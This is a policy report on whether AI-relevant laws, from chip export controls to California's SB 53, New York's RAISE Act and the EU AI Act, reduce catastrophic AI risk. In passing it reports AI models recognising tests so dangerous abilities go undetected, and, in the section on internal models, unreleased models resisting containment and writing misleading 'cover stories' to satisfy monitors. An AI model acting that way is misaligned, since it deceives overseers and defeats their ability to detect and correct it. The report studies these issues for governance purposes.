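# Do policies passed for other motives reduce catastrophic AI risk?

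## How can a law reduce a danger it was not written for?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through many laws, but legislators wrote few of them to prevent a catastrophe. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to hold back a rival state. Privacy laws protect personal data, copyright laws help authors get paid, and subsidies attract chip factories and data centres. Safety-motivated rules, meaning laws or commitments whose stated purpose includes preventing catastrophic harm from AI, are newer and less common. But a chip control or a copyright ruling also affects how soon a dangerous AI system is built, who has it first and how many others get a copy, which sometimes lowers the danger and sometimes raises it.

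### The danger in question

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or systems that pursue their own aims. Researchers set different thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on the scale of a war between states. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report also covers fraud, job losses and the decline of critical thinking among people who rely on AI. Those harms matter, but a law can reduce all of them without reducing catastrophic risk.

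A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale or helping to make a biological weapon. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine. Some are offensive, like carrying out cyberattacks and acquiring weapons. Others would help a system evade human oversight, for instance by recognising when someone is testing it. The list remains relevant. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), current international proposals for "red lines" cover unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with weapons.

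An AI model's abilities cause a catastrophe only if somebody misuses them or the model uses them against its developers' wishes, which researchers call misalignment. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest assuming that one of these will happen, and treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would then be enough to cause extreme harm. New abilities tend to appear first in frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and these abilities often surprise the people who trained the models.

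### Motive and effect

Arguments about AI laws often confuse three things: why legislators or officials made a rule (the motive of enactment), why officials apply it in a given case (the motive of use), and what then happens to the development, release and spread of AI (the effect). The effect need not match either motive.

The US Commerce Department can use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company that a named export now needs a licence. The legal power to send it may stem from old worries about weapons, and the official who sends it may be thinking of next month's trade talks or of one alarming AI model. Whatever the motives, the effect depends on whether the buyer finds another supplier.

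The motive behind a law is poor evidence about whether it lowers catastrophic AI risk, but decent evidence about its gaps and how long it will last. A government that wants to contain a rival will probably exempt its allies and watch the rival's laboratories more closely than its own. It may also lift the rule when relations improve, regardless of what AI systems can do by then.

Motive attribution is what observers believe, correctly or not, to be someone's reasons for supporting a policy. It affects the risk only by influencing who joins a coalition and whom the public trusts.

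### Where a law can act

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build an AI model, plus skilled people to combine them, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. It is the easiest input to regulate. Officials can find a data centre full of chips by its size and power demand, count the chips, and keep a buyer from getting them. They also need the cooperation of only a few firms, because a handful of companies dominate chip design, chip factories and the machines that print the chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are far easier to copy and share than chips.

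A limit on compute affects the danger from new frontier models, which need the most compute, but not the danger from models that already exist. Sastry and colleagues warn that it also misses specialised models that need little compute and may still have dangerous abilities. Better algorithms weaken the limit too, because they achieve the same ability with fewer chips. Limits on electricity work in much the same way but are less targeted. A region that refuses a data centre a grid connection slows medical research as well as weapons-relevant training, and the developer can build elsewhere.

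A law can also affect AI development by raising developers' costs or cutting their revenue. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so such a law reduces the number of developers. The firms with the least money drop out first, while the richest, which build the most capable models, are affected least. The effect of restricting data depends on which data is restricted. A rule that puts novels and newspapers out of reach may make a model worse at writing without reducing its knowledge of virology, while a rule on pathogen data would do roughly the reverse. A country that turns away skilled people slows its own developers and may speed up another country's, because those people take their knowledge of methods with them.

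Rules on release apply later, once a model exists. Pre-release review means that a government or outside body tests or approves a model before the public can use it. This addresses misuse by outsiders, and Shevlane and colleagues point out that deployment greatly increases a model's exposure to the world. But it does nothing about use inside the developer, where the model may be writing code, running experiments and helping to build its successor. A system that could escape human control could do so there without ever being released. Only a rule on internal use addresses that danger, and such a rule does not cover misuse by outsiders.

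*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a regulated AI laboratory, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step hazard and state hazard. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given strength in the world, and it builds up month by month. Limits on inputs mostly affect the training steps, and release rules affect part of the state hazard. A slowdown spreads the same training steps over more months, so it leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, unless somebody uses the months to make the models safer.

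Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Nobody can recall such a model after release, as Bengio and colleagues note, and its users can more easily remove the safeguards and run it where no one is monitoring. Rules on publishing the parameters or protecting them from theft affect how many people can misuse a model, but they do not change what the original developer can do with its own copy.

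A law can also give governments more information about AI development. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) sets out how companies that rent out compute could keep records on their largest customers, verify what those customers are doing and cut off the ones who break the rules. Officials need to know about a training run to stop it, although knowing about it is not enough by itself. Requiring developers to report test results also cannot fix a weakness in the tests themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected.

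### A leader and a follower

Suppose two developers are working towards the same dangerous capability. Without the law, the leader would reach it at month 0 and the follower at month L, a lead of L months. The law delays the leader by a months and the follower by b months, so the leader reaches the capability at month a and the follower at month L + b. The capability therefore first exists at month min(a, L + b), and the new lead is L + b − a months. A negative lead means that the follower has overtaken the leader.

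With L = 7, three laws give these results, all in months:

| Delay to leader (a) | Delay to follower (b) | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Capability first exists | New lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 | −3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

In the first case, the capability arrives three months later and the leader loses almost half its lead. In the second, the law delays the leader by ten months but the capability by only seven, because the follower develops it first. A law that binds only the leader, however strict, can never postpone the capability by more than L. A longer postponement requires delaying both developers, through a law that reaches both or an agreement between their governments. If a and b are both 10, the capability arrives at month 10 and the lead is still seven months.

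In the third case, the capability arrives exactly when it would have anyway, but the law gives the leading developer a lead of twelve months instead of seven. The developer can use that lead to stop and do safety work and still come first. The size of the lead limits which safety plans a developer can attempt. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans partly by the time available. A company using its own lead of two to nine months has a more modest plan than a company for which the US government has secured one to three years. A seven-month lead falls within the range for the modest plan, and twelve months is just enough for the more ambitious one.

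Seven is a plausible value for L if the two developers are in different countries. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. But the same group thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. The simple sum is flawed because it doesn't account for this slowdown. When the leader stops, the follower has less to copy and slows down too, even though the law doesn't apply to it. Suppose the law in the second case stops the leader just short of the capability. If the follower then needs twelve months to get there, the leader resumes at month 10 and keeps a two-month lead.

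In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two rivals, the follower also starts six months behind and twelve months from catching up. After both sides have kept to the pause for 24 months, the follower is less than six months from catching up. A short halt therefore sets the leader back less than the table suggests, but this cushion shrinks as the halt goes on.

The model also treats a and b as fixed, but developers may respond to a law by racing harder. It leaves out theft, and a thief who copies the leader's AI system can wipe out any lead in a day. It includes only two developers, but for misuse, when the hundredth group gets the capability may matter more than when the first one does.

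How much a delay reduces the danger depends on how people use the time. In Gan's numerical scenario, safety research has to cut the hazard of the final model by a factor of 57 to meet a ceiling of roughly 1 percent a month. With every chip on safety research, the hazard halves every 2.9 months, so this takes at least 17 months. A year of such work would cut the hazard by a factor of about 17, while a year in which the same chips only served customers would add no safety knowledge. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the general point is more secure than the numbers.

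### How a restriction can raise the risk

Displacement is the movement of a restricted activity to a developer, country or method that the rule does not reach. A laboratory may train its model abroad, smuggle in chips, or find a method that needs fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues count diversion, evasion and decoupling among the main weaknesses of controls on compute. Decoupling is the most lasting, because a country that builds its own chip industry in response to a control permanently escapes it. If the activity moves from a cautious developer to a careless one, the world is worse off than it would be without the rule.

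A restriction can also speed up the race. The follower's government may take it as proof that the technology is worth an all-out effort, and a leader that sees its margin shrinking may cut testing short. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a formal model in which two firms, under some conditions, both race at full speed forever.

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj, who has advised the US government on chip export controls, argues that whoever ran a strict worldwide regime over compute would hold enough power to make authoritarian rule permanent. He rejects the comparison between chips and uranium that defenders of strict controls often make, because governments can monitor uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity, while AI chips are general-purpose machines and policing them means looking into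 what everyone does with them. He spent months searching for a technical way to spot only the dangerous uses and concluded that there was probably none.

Sastry and colleagues also worry about centralised power but are more hopeful about the remedy. They propose exempting small-scale computing and developing monitoring that preserves privacy, but concede that some of these ideas still need fundamental research. The dispute is mostly about how strict the rules should be. thedavidsj accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers check who their customers are, but he objects more as the regime gets stricter.

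### Two side effects outside AI

Environmental law offers two cases in which scientists have measured what a rule did to a danger it was not aimed at.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to save the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons and related gases. Those gases also trap heat. Over a century, CFC-12 traps about 11,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007) compared emissions under the treaty with what they would have been if use of the gases had kept growing by 2 to 3 percent a year. Without the treaty, emissions in 2010 would have been equivalent to 15 to 18 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, against 1.4 billion with it. Ozone loss itself cools the planet a little, and manufacturers replaced some of the banned gases with others that also warm it, so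 the net reduction was 9.7 to 12.5 billion tonnes a year.

The Kyoto Protocol, which governments wrote to protect the climate, aimed in its first period to cut emissions by about 2 billion tonnes a year against business as usual. The Montreal Protocol, written to protect the ozone layer, did about five or six times as much for the climate as Kyoto aimed to do. Velders and colleagues caution that without the Montreal Protocol, governments would almost certainly have added ozone-depleting gases to the Kyoto Protocol, but later and when cuts were harder, so part of the benefit came from acting earlier. Members' motives also shifted, and from 1999 they began to consider how further steps under the Montreal Protocol might protect the climate as well as the ozone layer.

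The limit on sulphur in ship fuel, by contrast, added to warming. On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) cut the permitted share from 3.5 percent to 0.5 percent, mainly because sulphur oxides cause heart and lung disease. But sulphur particles also cool the planet by brightening clouds, which then reflect more sunlight. Two years before the cut, Sofiev, Winebrake and colleagues (2018) forecast in *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs* that it would prevent about 137,000 early deaths a year and remove about 80 percent of the cooling from ship pollution.

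How much warming followed is still disputed. Scientists express it as radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. For scale, Velders and colleagues put the forcing from carbon dioxide in 2010 at about 1.8.

- Jordan and Henry (2024), in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, got 0.139, give or take 0.019, from a climate model. They translate this into 0.046 °C of extra warming on average over 2020–2029, or two to three years' worth.
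- *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation* (2025) gives 0.074 for the change in clouds over three ocean regions, an effect that its title calls large but hard to detect.
- Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, suspect that recent models agree on 0.07 to 0.15 only because they share an assumption. The models make the particles in ship exhaust larger, and therefore fewer, than measurements suggest. With smaller particles, and more of the sulphur leaving the ship as particles, their own estimate rose from 0.10 to as much as 0.41.

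Nearly seven years after the rule began, researchers agree on the direction of the side effect, but their estimates of its size differ almost sixfold, even though satellites observe the physical system every day. Estimates of a law's effect on AI risk should have even wider margins of error.

The ship-fuel rule also moved some pollution from the air to the sea. Ships can go on burning the old fuel if they use scrubbers, which wash the sulphur out of the exhaust, and open-loop scrubbers discharge the washwater into the sea. By mid-July 2020, governments had reported about 2,359 scrubbers to the IMO. The IMO limits what the washwater may contain, and some ports have banned the discharge.

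### Five tests

The following five questions apply to any law that affects AI, whatever its purpose. The last has no counterpart in atmospheric chemistry, because it arises from AI developers and their governments changing their plans in response to a law.

- Whom does it bind? A law on the leader adds to a, and a law on the follower adds to b. Only a law that reaches both can postpone a capability by more than the existing lead.
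- Which activity does it restrict? Training, internal use, release and copying carry different dangers, and a strict rule on one may leave the others untouched.
- How easily can developers avoid it? What counts is the delay that remains after they have moved, smuggled, licensed or redesigned their way around the rule.
- How long does it last? In Gan's scenario compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that resumes after a year's pause, with its usual share of chips on research, works at twice its former pace. It then makes up part of the lost time.
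- How does it change what rivals do? They may slow down because they have less to copy, or spend more because they feel threatened, and the two responses can turn the same law into a protection or a hazard.

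## What do laws written for AI safety actually require?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed safety laws on the most capable AI models, and the White House has collected voluntary promises with a similar aim. The laws mostly require the largest developers to write a plan for managing the risk, follow it and report serious incidents. No official in the three American states can stop a training run or a release because a model is dangerous. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can have a model withdrawn from the European market, but only after it has been released there.

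### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. It covered models costing at least $100 million in computing power. According to an analysis that year by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have had to set up governance programmes before training. The final bill would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, they would not have been allowed to release it or use it for anything except training and evaluation.

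Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so his stated objection does not explain why he treated the two bills differently. The bills differ in the duties they impose. SB 53 does not ban dangerous releases, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that it also lacks the "kill switch" and outside audits of earlier proposals. One draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the Assembly committee, but legislators removed that requirement. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed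 it or asked for changes, according to the committee's September 2025 analysis.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the act sets fines only for large ones.

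The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The threshold is far lower than the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues suggest, so the law also covers much smaller disasters.

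A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased parameters from theft. The state does not set the thresholds or the safeguards. But the developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

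A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model by the day of release. An honest summary that describes a serious danger meets this requirement, and the developer can still release the model unless its own framework forbids it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer doesn't have to report that a spy has copied a frontier model if nobody has been hurt yet. The definition is broader for deception. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside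 a test designed to provoke it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost its strictest provision after the legislature passed it. The version passed in 2025, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed amendments with the legislature. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they brought the act into line with California's.

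The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's thresholds and most of its duties. Developers get 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

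From 2027, the act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the act gives the office no safety grounds for rejecting one. A developer that never files pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus what it owes towards the costs.

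Illinois went further on verification by requiring annual audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act applies to the same large developers as New York's, with the same 72-hour deadline and maximum fines. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an independent auditor until 2028. The auditor will check each year whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work.

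The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, includes rules meant to keep the auditor independent of the developer. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

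A developer could escape these rules by keeping its models out of the three states, but that would be expensive. Legislators estimate that the states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois, so displacement is a smaller problem than it would be for a law in one small state. None of the three laws covers models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the developer is.

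### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, list these as risk assessment, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave) and incident reporting. The EU has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it applies regardless of the developer's revenue. A developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California, New York or Illinois.

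The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. No other safety-motivated law described here grants such a power. But developers don't need approval before releasing a model, so the Commission acts after the model is already in use, and a recall achieves little once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

### Federal promises

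On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. A consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* said Trump put off signing the stricter version after objections from industry figures, including the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

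This is a weak form of pre-release review. Participation is voluntary, the order creates no licensing scheme, and the government can examine a model but cannot block its release. Officials were due to finish the framework for these reviews by 1 August. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations was still asking the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders could not know what the government tests for or what it does when a model fails.

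The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

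The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. According to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

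In early December neither deadline had passed. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still have no completed audit a year later. Still, the Accord may put auditors inside these companies a year before Illinois requires it.

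### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these rules apply when a model is released, and the most capable models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026, Axios) draws on more than two dozen sources. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

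The rules differ widely on internal use.

| Rule | Can officials block a release? | What it requires for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No | The framework must cover it, and the state gets confidential summaries of risk assessments |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | No, but the developer must file a disclosure statement | As in California, on a schedule that the state office accepts |
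| SB 315, Illinois (from 2027, in part 2028) | No, but the developer must file a disclosure statement | As in California (in the engrossed text), with a yearly audit |
| EU AI Act | Not beforehand, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn | Little, unless the model is also on the EU market |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Nothing |
| White House Accord | No | Internal controls and an outside auditor, all voluntary |

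The state laws require more than their reputation as transparency laws suggests. California already requires large developers to plan for the possibility that a model they use internally gets around oversight. Every three months, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

This duty has gaps. The developer may choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, and its own framework determines how often and how thoroughly it assesses the risk. The summaries are also exempt from public records law. The public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, so a company never has to publish one for a model it decides is too dangerous to release.

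Some of the behaviour Mills describes could fall under SB 53's deception clause. Her sources said the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The developer would have to report this if it happened outside a test designed to elicit it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk is that high, so the state may never hear of a case the developer considers minor.

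### Have these rules changed what developers do?

It is hard to show that these laws have changed what developers do. Published safety frameworks are the most visible result, but the main developers had them before any law required it. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, and New York's legislators repeated the point. The laws can still make a developer without a framework write one, and penalize a developer that ignores the one it has. To measure that effect, someone would have to compare what developers promised in their frameworks, and how well they kept those promises, before and after January 2026.

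Incident reports would be better evidence, but developers file them confidentially. California is due to publish anonymised totals from 1 January 2027, and New York a year later. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from official figures how many incidents developers are reporting, if any.

Developers have slowed down in some cases. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. In her account, neither company attributed the change to a law. Both had commercial and reputational reasons to act after unreleased models caused what Mills calls some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because of a government order, but the Commerce Department issued that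 order under export controls, not a safety law.

### What compliance costs

The costs of these laws appear to be small, though the benefits are hard to see. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the costs in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his site Astral Codex Ten, with SB 53 and the RAISE Act in mind. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, because companies pay higher salaries. OpenAI's GPT-6 would likely cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, by his figures, so testing would be at most about a thousandth of the total.

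People at AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested that the total would be 1 percent of training costs. He guessed that the next round of demands, for outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1 percent. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement.

According to Alexander, a tenfold compute advantage gives the United States a lead of one to two years over China. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, losing 2 percent of that advantage shortens the lead by 0.9 percent, or three to six days. In the leader-follower model, this makes the leader's delay close to zero. The argument that such laws would let China win the race is therefore weak. But so short a delay also cannot usefully postpone a dangerous capability, so any benefit from these laws has to come from safer models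 or better-informed governments.

The estimate depends heavily on the size of the training budget. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading system in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and $25 million is 5 percent of a $500 million budget. The 1 percent figure is an informal opinion from people in the industry. It also covers only the cost of testing for dangers, and leaves out what a developer loses if it finds one. A developer whose framework forbids it to release a model that fails its tests could lose months of revenue, far more than the tests cost.

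### Paperwork or a foundation for enforcement?

Critics can fairly say that these laws mainly require documents. Developers write their own standards, assess their own compliance and can revise the standards later. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that even the Illinois audits test companies against their own commitments. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act had provisions that would have stopped a release, but both governors insisted on something weaker.

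The usual reply is that disclosure makes later enforcement possible. This is partly true because the laws make developers' published promises legally binding. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The laws also protect some employees who speak out. In California, staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety. Given the fears that employees described to Mills, this protection may be the most useful part of the act, but it may not cover a researcher who only trains models.

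The documents could also matter in court. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Someone harmed by a model could cite the developer's framework as evidence that the developer knew of the danger and skipped its own precautions. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. New York's law partly guards against vagueness by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's requires only a description of the developer's approach.

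Liability is a weak defence against the worst outcomes, though. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as the possible harm grows, and nobody can sue after a lasting loss of human control. Against those dangers, a disclosure helps only if somebody can act on it before the harm occurs. California's officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York's may share them with other government bodies. The federal government can take a model out of use at short notice, using powers that Congress did not write with AI catastrophes in mind.

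## How far have chip export controls held back Chinese AI?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. China now has far less compute than the United States, but its best models trail the best American ones by only several months. It is hard to tell how much of that gap the controls caused, because Chinese developers also have less money and lose skilled people to American laboratories, and they can narrow the gap by copying American models.

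### What the controls were for

When the Commerce Department announced the controls, it gave military and human rights reasons. It said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, monitor its own citizens and develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The department did not mention AI accidents or the loss of human control.

Chip historian Chris Miller gives a fuller account in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). American pressure on Chinese chipmaking increased in 2018, when the US began urging the Netherlands to block sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuits. In 2022 the US shifted its aim from holding back Chinese technology in general to holding back Chinese AI. Officials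 had been following research on scaling laws, the finding that models become more capable when developers train them with more compute. If the pattern continued, a country without advanced chips would fall behind in AI.

Other analysts describe the purpose of the controls similarly. McGuire (2025) writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the goal was to maximise America's advantage by making it hard for China to develop or run AI models at scale. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI and only secondarily about semiconductors.

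So concern about AI progress did motivate the controls, but officials worried more about who would have powerful AI than about what it might do. That has not changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said its newest rule was meant to close a gap in existing restrictions and protect national security (BIS, 2026).

### How officials classify a chip

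Officials score a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is about the same at either length. Nvidia's H100, for example, does about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and about 990 trillion at 16 bits. Both give a TPP of roughly 15,800.

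The main threshold is 4,800. It sits just below the score of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second at 8 bits | TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | Just above |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | More than three times as high |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | About half |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. Since 2023, a lower tier of the controls has also covered weaker chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area. For a chip as dense as the H20, that tier starts at a processing performance score of 2,400. The H20 scores 2,368, just below the threshold.

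TPP doesn't measure memory speed. The H20 reads data from its memory faster than the H100 does, which makes it good at running trained models despite its low TPP. A single threshold also gives chip designers a target, and Nvidia has twice redesigned its products to comply with the rules.

### Four years of changes

The controls have tightened overall, with several reversals.

- October 2022: The first rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links, kept the processing power and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800.
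- October 2023: The Commerce Department dropped the test for link speed, which brought both chips under the rule, and added the limits on density.
- December 2024: The controls reached high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that leading AI chips rely on.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the parameters of some models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.
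- April 2025: The government effectively banned the H20, at a cost to Nvidia of $5.5 billion according to ITIF (2025), a think tank that opposed the ban. It allowed sales again that summer.
- January 2026: The government began to consider licences for the H200, which has about the same processing power as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. The chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them.
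- November 2026: The Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips in other countries, and Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a summit between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Nothing in that history suggests that officials had concluded Chinese AI had become less dangerous.

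### How much compute China has

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The researchers worked from the supply of memory, because a shortage of HBM limits Huawei's production more than anything else does. By their estimate, Huawei will make:

- 750,000 chips that use slower memory in place of HBM
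- 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in during 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 with other smuggled HBM

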